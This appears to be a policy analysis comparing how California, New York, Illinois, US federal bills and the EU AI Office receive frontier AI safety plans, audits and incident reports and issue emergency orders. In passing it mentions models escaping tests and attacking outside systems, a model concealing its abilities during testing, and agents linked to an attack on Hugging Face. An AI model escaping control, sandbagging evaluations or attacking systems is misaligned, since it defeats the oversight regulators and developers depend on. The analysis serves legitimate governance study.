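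A handful of specialists can read incident reports and call the right people. They could not check the safety testing of several developers at once, but SB 53 does not require them to. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, a group that advocates AI regulation, objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". More staff at the emergency office would not answer this objection, because the office has no power to inspect a developer.

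In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that quarterly summaries of internal-use risk were unnecessary, and that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from the emergency office. The office's cybersecurity unit and the law's strict limits on access partly address the risk of theft. But a store of every large developer's assessments would still attract spies, and the danger would grow if the state required full assessments instead of summaries.

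### New York's financial regulator

New York also chose different offices at first. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to send incident reports and redacted safety plans to both the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Either could have requested a plan with only the redactions that federal law required. Under the 2026 amendments, incident reports go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services instead, and officials lose their express right to see the less redacted plan.

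New York's Department of Financial Services has relevant experience for this role. It supervises some of the country's largest banks and insurers, and its examiners routinely read documents that those companies would never publish. Since 2017 it has required financial companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same period that the RAISE Act allows for critical safety incidents. Its lawyers are used to opponents with large legal budgets. It has also licensed cryptocurrency businesses since 2015, which required it to learn a new technology.

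The act reflects the department's usual practices. Its disclosure statements give the state a register of the large developers it oversees and their main owners. Financial regulators usually want to know who controls a company, because an owner can push it into risks that its managers would avoid. The register might show, for example, that a foreign government's investment fund had bought a large stake in a developer. The register also gives officials someone to call after an incident.

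The act charges developers a fee to help fund the new office, much as banks and insurers pay for their own supervision. If the office cost $5 million a year and five developers split that equally, each would pay $1 million, less than 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million. A fee protects the office from budget cuts when the state is short of money. It could also make officials reluctant to upset the few companies that pay it, but that risk is modest as long as the law makes payment compulsory and developers cannot switch to another regulator.

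New York's office can also make rules, which is its main advantage over California's. California's emergency office may adopt regulations that recognise equivalent federal requirements, but SB 53 gives it no general power to fill gaps in the law. New York's department opened a portal for developers in November 2026, before the state's act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

A critic could reply that the new office has the department's name and procedures but lacks most of the power the department has over banks. A bank that defies the department may lose its licence to operate in New York, whereas an AI developer needs no licence from it. The new office must also rely on the Attorney General to deal with a serious violation.

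Another weakness is expertise, since a bank examiner's skill at finding hidden losses in accounts is little help in deciding whether a model concealed its abilities during a test. An office without technical staff may come to focus on what its parent department does well, such as checking that forms are complete and deadlines are met. Hiring could correct this, and the fee should help to pay for it. The department also doesn't operate round the clock as an emergency agency does, so a developer facing an immediate danger to life would still do better to call the police.

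New York's choice of its financial regulator makes most sense if the state expects to build a permanent regulator and wants to start with the rules, records and legal staff of an established one. The state's disaster agency would have been better for taking an urgent call about an escaped model.

### Illinois and its compulsory auditors

Illinois kept the pairing of emergency office and attorney general that New York had abandoned. Its act, which began as SB 315, gives the lead role to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which consults the Attorney General. Both receive incident reports, so the Attorney General does not depend on the emergency agency to learn of a possible violation. But unless the two offices agree on who contacts the developer, each may assume the other is following up.

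Unlike most disaster agencies, the agency is also a technical regulator. It absorbed the state's Department of Nuclear Safety in 2003, and it licenses and inspects users of radioactive material. Its staff therefore know something about supervising dangerous technology in private hands. Their experience with inspections might carry over to AI, although their knowledge of radiation does not.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that will rely on mandatory private audits, starting in 2028, to supply the expertise its agency lacks. The agency can therefore stay small, which costs taxpayers little and means the state does not have to compete with developers on salaries.

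Letting the developer choose and pay its auditor weakens the audit. An auditor that reports too many problems may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. State officials receive only the redacted report, so they will struggle to tell a thorough audit from a lenient one.

There may also be too few competent auditors. When California's legislature considered compulsory audits in July 2025, critics said the auditing market was immature, and the bill's author agreed to delay the requirement until 2030 before dropping it. Illinois has set a date two years earlier than that. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits while lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. A fixed date does give new firms a reason to enter the market, which was part of the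 California committee's case for setting one.

### California's standards for auditors and verifiers

In 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills that began to build a market for AI auditing in California, though the state did not yet require anyone to use it. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California's release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026). SB 813 provides a framework for independent verification organisations.

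The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood on July 1, before enactment. That version would take effect only if AB 1405 also became law. A seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission would write two sets of standards. One would let auditors check whether a system meets the minimum requirements of state law, and the other would describe practice well above that minimum. An auditor able to judge a system against the higher standard could qualify as an independent verification organisation, which the committee likened to a "super-auditor".

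The commission would also write procedures for suspending or removing an auditor from the registry, for example because of a conflict of interest or a misleading report. This would partly answer the objection to the Illinois model, since an auditor that was too lenient with its client could lose its registration. The state would still have to discover the fault, which is more likely if officials can read the full audit.

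Two of the commission's seven seats would go to businesses that develop or deploy AI, and only one to an academic expert in AI safety. The others would go to representatives of civil society and workers, the head of the state accountancy board, and the Attorney General or a delegate. The commission would be a reasonable group to write rules on auditors' independence, but it would need outside help to write technical standards for frontier models. The bill would require it to consult working groups.

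These laws do not require frontier developers to hire anyone. Under the version of SB 813 before the committee, failure to meet one of the commission's standards would not by itself create legal liability, and according to the analysis, California had not yet enacted a requirement for independent audits. The commission would sit in the state's Business and Consumer Services Agency, adding another office to a system that already involved the emergency office, the Department of Technology and the Attorney General.

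### From receiving body to regulator

The incidents of summer 2026 changed Newsom's position. In September he issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order directed agencies to implement SB 813 and AB 1405 quickly and convened four experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

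The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report on November 18, after consulting the experts and the emergency office. According to the Governor of California's summary, the report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. Developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

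If the state sets the standard, its officials must know enough to write it and to recognise when a developer falls short. California declined to set one in 2024 and again in 2025, when it let each company decide what to promise. A reason to revisit that decision is that models have since escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, which makes it harder to argue that there is too little evidence of danger to justify standards.

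AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, would put much of this into law. Her office says the emergency office could issue orders to contain a critical safety incident, which might mean suspending a model. The emergency office now has almost no power over developers, and the bill would give it more than any other state agency in the country has.

The bill would also place outsiders inside the largest companies. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes them as independent safety auditors, while the bill's author calls them embedded evaluators. The state would assign them, so a developer could not replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. In this respect the bill goes further than Illinois's law, and it would restore, in a stronger form, the outside checks that legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025.

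The bill would bring more companies under the law, as Washenko (2026) notes in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. It would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 uses revenue. A well-funded start-up with no product to sell could therefore qualify. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, that the bill would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure. Both changes would add to the emergency office's work.

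AB 1 has a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center to support that work. A permanent centre could help the state keep specialists together, so that they can use their knowledge of one incident when the next occurs. Its value will depend on whether the legislature funds enough staff and salaries high enough to retain them.

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, would go further and let the emergency office limit the computing resources that developers devote to frontier AI research, according to Newsweek. The office could also delay a developer's internal use of models that automate AI research. Suspending a model after an accident at least resembles emergency work, but deciding how fast an industry may develop its technology is economic regulation, and nothing in the office's history suggests that it is ready for this.

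### Objections to the California plan

One objection to AB 1 is that disaster officials do not know enough to suspend a model. They could mistakenly order a suspension that cuts off hospitals and businesses that depend on the model, or they might hesitate until the damage was done. Supporters can answer that somebody has to decide, and that today the only person who can is an executive whose company loses money by stopping. The embedded evaluators could also give the office information it now lacks. Even so, broad emergency powers need limits, such as requiring that each order expire soon and can be challenged quickly in court.

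State assignment would not guarantee the evaluators' independence either. People who spend every day inside a company come to like their colleagues and to see problems as the company does, and some will hope for a job with it. Rotating evaluators between developers and banning them from joining a company they had recently evaluated would help, though both measures would shrink an already small pool of candidates. Drawing evaluators from registered auditors might ease the shortage, but only if the auditors' firms did not also sell services to the developers.

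Developers may also become less frank with an office that can stop their work. A company that now asks the emergency office for advice risks little more than a referral to the Attorney General. Under AB 1, the same request might lead to an order suspending its most valuable model. However, the bill would depend less on voluntary candour, since evaluators would already be on site and the office could demand information. On balance the change looks worthwhile, because companies volunteer so little information under the current law.

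Some critics of such bills argue that demanding rules favour the largest companies, which can afford to comply. Mowshowitz replies that AB 1 and SB 27 meaningfully restrict only frontier laboratories, and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This reply is persuasive for companies far behind the frontier, but weaker for a well-funded newcomer that spends just over $100 million on research, because it would face the strictest duties alongside much richer rivals.

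The emergency office may be busy with another disaster when it needs to respond to an AI incident. If a model escaped during a major wildfire or earthquake, the office's leaders would rightly put people in immediate danger first. The Preparedness Center could reduce this problem if it had its own staff and budget, and if its head could issue an urgent order without waiting for the director. A separate AI regulator would avoid the conflict, but it would take longer to set up and would start without a round-the-clock operation.

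Attorney General Rob Bonta's department is co-sponsoring both bills, even though the new emergency powers would go to another office. Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign AB 1 and will choose who runs the office that would issue the emergency orders.

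## Commerce, Energy or a new agency: the choice for a US national body

Congress has not yet decided which national body should receive safety plans. In an April 2024 framework for limiting extreme AI risks, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King suggested an interagency committee, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy or a new agency. By December 2026, all three leading bills assigned the role to Commerce.

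### The case for each home

The senators' model for an interagency committee was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, through which several departments jointly review foreign purchases of American companies. Frontier AI also concerns several departments. The Department of Energy understands nuclear weapons, the Department of Homeland Security works on critical infrastructure, and the intelligence agencies know what foreign governments are trying to steal. A committee could combine this knowledge without moving anyone to a new office. But a committee has few staff of its own to read safety plans, and each member may expect another to act.

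A version of this option already exists without a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that President Trump's task force on superintelligence, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Republican Mike Rounds urged Clayton and the president's science adviser to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Although a task force can act within weeks, a president can close it just as quickly.

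Commerce has the advantage of already employing people who test frontier models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the department renamed it in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The department also includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, and the bureau that controls exports of advanced chips.

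The usual objection to Commerce is that it exists to help American business. A secretary who promotes American AI abroad may be reluctant to suspend a leading American model. Developers may also be more guarded with CAISI, which now tests their models voluntarily, if it gains the power to punish them. This matters less if the law compels them to cooperate.

Romney and his colleagues chose Commerce when they turned their framework into a bill. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in December 2024, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill also covered advanced chips and infrastructure-as-a-service (computing power rented over the internet). It lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

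The Department of Energy has the strongest technical claim. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons, run some of the world's fastest computers and employ scientists with security clearances. An office there could test whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon. Few people elsewhere are allowed access to the knowledge needed to judge this. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require the department to run a testing programme that developers would have to take part in to deploy an advanced model.

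But Energy has little experience of regulating software companies, and it is a customer and research partner of several frontier developers. Congress broke up one of the department's predecessors, the Atomic Energy Commission, in 1974 after critics complained of a similar conflict between promoting nuclear power and policing its safety. Energy's laboratories would probably be more useful as testers for another regulator than as the regulator.

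A new agency could start with a single purpose and no industry to promote. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, favours an independent agency. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked for a new licensing agency when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. By March 2025 OpenAI was instead proposing a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, which Commerce would oversee.

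A new agency would be slow to start, because it would first need a head, a building, secure computers, lawyers and rules. An existing department could provide most of these on the first day. The models would keep changing while the new agency was being set up, so its supporters have to show that its independence would be worth the delay. A Supreme Court decision in 2026 has made that harder to show.

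### From a testing centre to an Under Secretary

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would build the national body around CAISI. According to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft would formally establish the centre within Commerce, and the Secretary would appoint its director. The centre would write voluntary standards on matters such as resistance to tampering, study national security risks and monitor foreign competitors.

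The draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the centre pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year including equipment and overheads, the annual sum would support 250 people. An authorisation is only permission to spend, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in its annual budget.

Later that month the House Science Committee advanced another Obernolte bill, which would also put the centre into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill text names it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and gives the Secretary 60 days to establish it inside NIST (House Science Committee, 2026). NIST's scientific culture would protect technical work from some political pressure, but NIST would be less suited to housing an office that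 has to give companies orders.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, gives most of the work to the new Under Secretary for AI Security and does not mention CAISI. The House text gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write rules on the minimum requirements for safety plans, the licensing of verifiers, and when a change to a model or plan is large enough to require a new disclosure.

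Each set of rules would go through the ordinary federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and answers the important ones. Six months is very little time for this, even for an agency with experienced staff. The Under Secretary would have the same six months to set up the confidential channels for incident reports and risk assessments.

The officer could also raise the thresholds that decide which developers the act covers, but could not lower them. This protects small companies from an ambitious regulator. But it suits AI poorly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. A dangerous model might one day need fewer than 10^26 operations, and Congress would then have to amend the act to cover it.

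A large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. This resembles a licence, but the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing a complete statement. The office would keep a public register of developers that had filed. The statement would name all owners of 5% or more of a privately held developer, or 50% or more of a publicly traded one.

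The office would have access to more information than any of the state bodies. A developer that redacts its published safety plan would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could also ask a very large developer or its verifier for the unredacted assessment and the evidence behind it. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan makes the bill sound weaker than it is, because it mentions only the redacted audit reports that officials would receive.

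### The Commerce Secretary's emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model if that activity posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary first but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement that the danger exists, without waiting for a technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger left no time. The order would bind the developer as soon as the government served it. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so that a developer could not avoid it by slightly changing the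 model.

A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have another 30 days to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, but would also choose the hearing officer.

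A final order would need a written finding that explained the facts. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. One provisional order followed by one final order could keep a model out of use for 135 days. The Secretary would have to lift the order earlier if the danger passed. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

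These limits would prevent a temporary suspension from becoming permanent, but the protection against a mistaken provisional order is much weaker. Unless a company raised a constitutional claim, no court could review such an order until the Secretary issued a final one, and a Secretary who let the provisional order lapse after 45 days would never have to defend it in court. That would be a serious gap for a company whose customers could move to a rival in six weeks. A hearing before a judge, perhaps within a week, would put little burden on the government if its evidence was good.

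The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, and calls that risk imminent when it is "present or impending". On a literal reading, only the risk must be present or impending, and the harm itself could be years away. A Secretary could then suspend any model that materially increased the chance of a future attack. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but Congress could settle the question by requiring that the harm be likely to happen soon.

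The bill's warning system covers fewer companies than its emergency power. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the very largest developers, probably about five companies, would have to retain a verifier. Incidents at other developers would reach the Under Secretary, who would have no express duty to pass them on. The Secretary would have no duty to act on a warning from either source.

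There is a reasonable case for giving the decision to a cabinet member, because whoever orders something as disruptive as suspending a widely used model should answer to the president and Congress. Under the bill, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through an order by the Secretary. This would protect developers from improvised pressure by several departments at once.

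However, the facts would often come from outside Commerce. If scientists at an Energy laboratory found that a model could help design a nuclear device, they would have to convince Commerce, which has no comparable expertise. The bill does not require the Secretary to consult Energy, Homeland Security or the intelligence agencies. Requiring the Secretary to consult whichever department knows most about the danger would add the best feature of the interagency option without making an emergency order depend on a committee vote.

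### An office without a budget or investigators

The July bill creates its central office in a single line of the definitions section, under which the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. No section establishes the office, sets a term for its head or authorises funding. Every other Under Secretary of Commerce needs a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation.

Letting the Secretary make the appointment could help meet the 180-day deadlines, because Senate confirmation can take months and an office without a head would struggle to write rules. But senators would lose the chance to question the appointee about technical knowledge or ties to developers. The officer would also depend entirely on a Secretary who could dismiss them for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

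Congress could not easily solve this by giving the Under Secretary a protected term if the Commerce Secretary still made the appointment. Under the Constitution, a department head may appoint only inferior officers, who work under the supervision of someone the Senate has confirmed. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Health Secretary's appointment of a task force on preventive care, partly because the secretary could remove its members at will. If the Commerce Secretary could not remove the Under Secretary at will, a developer could argue that both the appointment and the office's rules were invalid. Presidential appointment with Senate confirmation would avoid that argument.

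Funding is a more immediate problem. The bill lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of the disclosure statements. The fee could not fund writing standards for safety plans, reviewing incident reports or supervising verifiers. New York's fee helps to fund its whole office. A federal fee could do the same at no cost to taxpayers, and the companies could easily afford it.

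Without money, the office could not compete with developers for specialists. CAISI has struggled to keep its own, and by July 2026 it had lost Paul Christiano, one of the best-known AI safety researchers, and Chris Fall, another senior figure. A new office would also compete with CAISI for the same few specialists unless Congress merged the two or made CAISI the office's technical arm.

The office would have some investigative power, despite the complaint that it would have none. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example after a model escaped. The verifier could demand access to records, staff and systems, and the Under Secretary could read the unredacted result. The office could also require, by rule, more detail in incident reports than the bill does. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised SB 53 for lacking a systematic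 way to verify compliance, but that criticism would hardly apply to the largest developers under this bill.

The complaint is fair for everyone else. Suppose a developer that has spent $2 billion on AI reports a loss of control in three sentences. The developer is too small to need a licensed verifier, so the Under Secretary cannot order an extra assessment. The office has no power to subpoena documents or question employees. It could ask the developer for more information, or urge the Attorney General to sue and obtain evidence through the court. Giving the office the power to demand information from a developer of any size after a critical safety incident would close most of this gap.

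These weaknesses reinforce one another because many of the bill's duties depend on the office. The largest developers would have to retain a verifier within a year of the Under Secretary licensing the first one with capacity to take them on. If that licence came nine months after enactment, the duty would begin 21 months after enactment, and if the office never licensed anybody, it would never begin. Because the July bill would also displace parts of the states' laws, a slow start by the office could leave the country with less oversight than before.

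### Independence after the Supreme Court's ruling

Congress used to protect regulators from political pressure by letting the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies only if they neglected their duties or behaved improperly. The Supreme Court upheld this limit for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935. In June 2026 it ended such protection for agency officials, in a case that began when President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner. The Federal Reserve may remain an exception, since the Court described it in 2025 as uniquely structured.

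The decision removes much of what distinguished a new agency from an office in Commerce. Congress could still create an AI commission with five members from both parties, but a president could dismiss any of them for refusing to approve a favoured company's model. A commission would keep some advantages, such as a dedicated budget and public votes, but these seem too small to justify a long delay in setting it up.

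The Cyber Safety Review Board shows why a statute still matters. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022, under an executive order, to investigate major computer intrusions much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. The cyber board could not subpoena evidence, but its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service identified a series of avoidable failures at the company. In January 2025 the department used a memo to end the memberships of all its advisory committees, including this one. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks.

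The National Transportation Safety Board has lasted about sixty years because Congress gave it duties, money and legal powers that no department can revoke by memo. The president's superintelligence task force lacks that protection, as the cyber board did. CAISI is only slightly safer, because Congress has not yet written it into law either.

A statute and protected funding cannot make an agency work if its leaders don't want it to. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of through annual votes in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to ask for the next payment. A national AI body would face the same risk under a president who disliked its work.

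The better protections therefore work even if the head of the office is timid or partisan. Firm statutory deadlines help because a court can order an agency to meet them. A duty to publish reasons for its decisions also helps, because it makes a favour to one company harder to hide. Career specialists with good pay and long contracts can keep knowledge in the office when its leaders change.

Giving other people access to the same information may be the strongest protection. Under the July bill, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and verifiers' assessments, and could sue if the federal government did nothing. An Under Secretary who buried an alarming report would know that officials in California or New York might have read it too. Wider access would increase the risk of leaks, but having several independent readers is safer than relying on a promise that one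 official will resist pressure.

### Private certifiers under public supervision

If a public body is so hard to staff and protect, Congress could leave most of the technical work to private organisations. The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a detailed version of this in 2025. Under his plan, the government would authorise and lightly supervise private bodies that certify frontier developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

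Ball's approach has several advantages. Private certifiers can pay salaries close to what developers pay, and can change their tests as soon as models change, whereas a federal agency needs months to revise a rule. Several certifiers could try different methods at the same time, so one mistaken idea about safety would not bind the whole industry. A president would also find it harder to help or punish a particular developer through organisations outside the government.

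The main objection, which also applies to Illinois's audits, is that a developer can choose a lenient certifier, and the government needs skilled staff to notice. The liability protection makes a mistake worse, because people harmed by a badly certified model could lose their claim against the company that built it. The developer that most needs checking might also stay out of a voluntary system.

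The FRONTIER Act borrows from this approach but makes verification compulsory for the largest developers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit a plan describing its tests, how it keeps them up to date and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks could advise on these decisions.

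A licensed verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would correct any weakness, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether that plan was good enough. If new evidence undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have a week to submit a further report. This is much closer supervision than a yearly audit and suits models whose abilities can change within months.

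The bill would give legal protection to the verifier, whereas Ball's proposal would give it to the developer. A licensed verifier could not be held liable for a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A developer that caused harm could still face claims under other laws. The immunity would encourage cautious firms to enter a market where one lawsuit could otherwise ruin them. But it would also remove the fear of negligence suits, which helps keep accountants and engineers careful.

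The main deterrent to careless verification would then be the threat of losing a licence, and its effectiveness would depend on the office enforcing it. An Under Secretary with a small staff might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three organisations could do the work. Yearly reports from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would at least show whether the market was growing and whether verifiers were independent.

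AVERI, a research institute that promotes auditing of frontier AI, welcomed the bill. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, its policy director, Nat Purser, praised the "strong auditing provisions" and the improvements on the June draft, but asked for further changes. The praise for the auditing provisions is unsurprising given the institute's purpose. Private verifiers would reduce the number of specialists the government needs, but those specialists would have to be very good, because they would be assessing the verifiers' work.

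### The bills of November and December 2026

Congress moved more slowly than the sponsors hoped. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pressed for a September committee session to amend the bill and wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across both chambers. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

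Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by early December, although Trahan said the two were still talking. Hashim and colleagues describe the updated bill as the least prescriptive of the three leading bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards. It still relies on independent verification organisations, but unlike the July bill, it leaves stronger state laws in place.

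Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the evaluations. According to the same account, this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. A statute would improve on informal approval by setting known rules, but the regulator would still face the difficulties of approval, including delays if it had too few staff.

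The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, relies most heavily on the government's own experts. Officials would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

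| Proposal | National body | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | AI Safety Review Office in Commerce | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Department of Energy | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | CAISI in Commerce | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act took over its core |
| House Science Committee's bill (June 2026) | Centre within NIST | Through committee; not enacted |
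| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Not enacted; Trahan has revised it |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |

Of the three leading proposals, the SAFE AI Act would depend most on a well-funded public body. Testing models inside several companies would take more officials, with deeper knowledge, than reading verifiers' reports. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. The delay would at least give CAISI time to recruit. But the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, so for more than a year a Secretary could halt models while the officials best placed to advise on them were not yet at work.

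Bills that have not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the new Congress after winning the midterm election. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, forecasts more congressional oversight and enforcement-related activity. Congress can hold hearings without the president's agreement, but a law needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Commerce is the most practical place for the new body, provided that the law gives the body a budget, the power to demand information and a formal right to use Energy's laboratories.

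## The European Commission's AI Office: one body that receives, investigates and fines

The European Union has given one institution most of the jobs that American laws and bills divide between agencies. Under the AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce the duties of companies that develop general-purpose AI models. It does so through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission's digital department and has no separate legal identity. National authorities still enforce the rules for many AI systems, the products that companies build on these models, so Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls the overall arrangement a hybrid.

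The Act's strictest duties cover models with systemic risk, whatever the developer's revenue. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission can add other models with comparable capabilities or impact.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, less than a month before the Commission's powers over models took effect. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the amendments kept these powers and also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that run on their developer's own model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. OpenAI therefore answers to the same office for both a model and the chatbot that runs on it.

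### What a developer sends

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. A representative who has reason to think the developer is violating its duties must resign and tell the AI Office why.

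The Act does not mention a safety plan. It requires developers of these models to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The safety plan comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that companies can use to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

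A signatory must complete a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's name for a safety plan, within four weeks of notifying the Commission. It has five more business days to give the AI Office the unredacted text and must reassess the plan at least once a year.

The signatory must also send a Model Report for each model by the time it releases that model in the EU. If its safety plan promises to withhold any model that scores too high on a test for biological weapons, the report should explain how the model did on that test and why release is acceptable. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office accepts that the signatory is acting in good faith and receives an interim version.

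Developers do not need the AI Office's approval before release. The office reviews signatories' safety plans and, unlike its counterparts in the three American states, receives them in full.

The Code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
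| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Unlike SB 53, the Code requires a report of stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt. Its category for cybersecurity breaches also seems to cover July's attack on Hugging Face. If the Act applied to that incident, which is disputed, OpenAI had until July 25 to report it, five days after it linked its agents to the attack.

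Meta is the best-known developer that had not signed the Code by May 2026. The Code's deadlines do not bind it, but it must still follow the Act, which requires only that it report serious incidents "without undue delay". A non-signatory that reported a breach after three weeks could argue that it needed the time to investigate. The Commission would probably cite the Code's five-day deadline as evidence of what is reasonable, and a court might agree.

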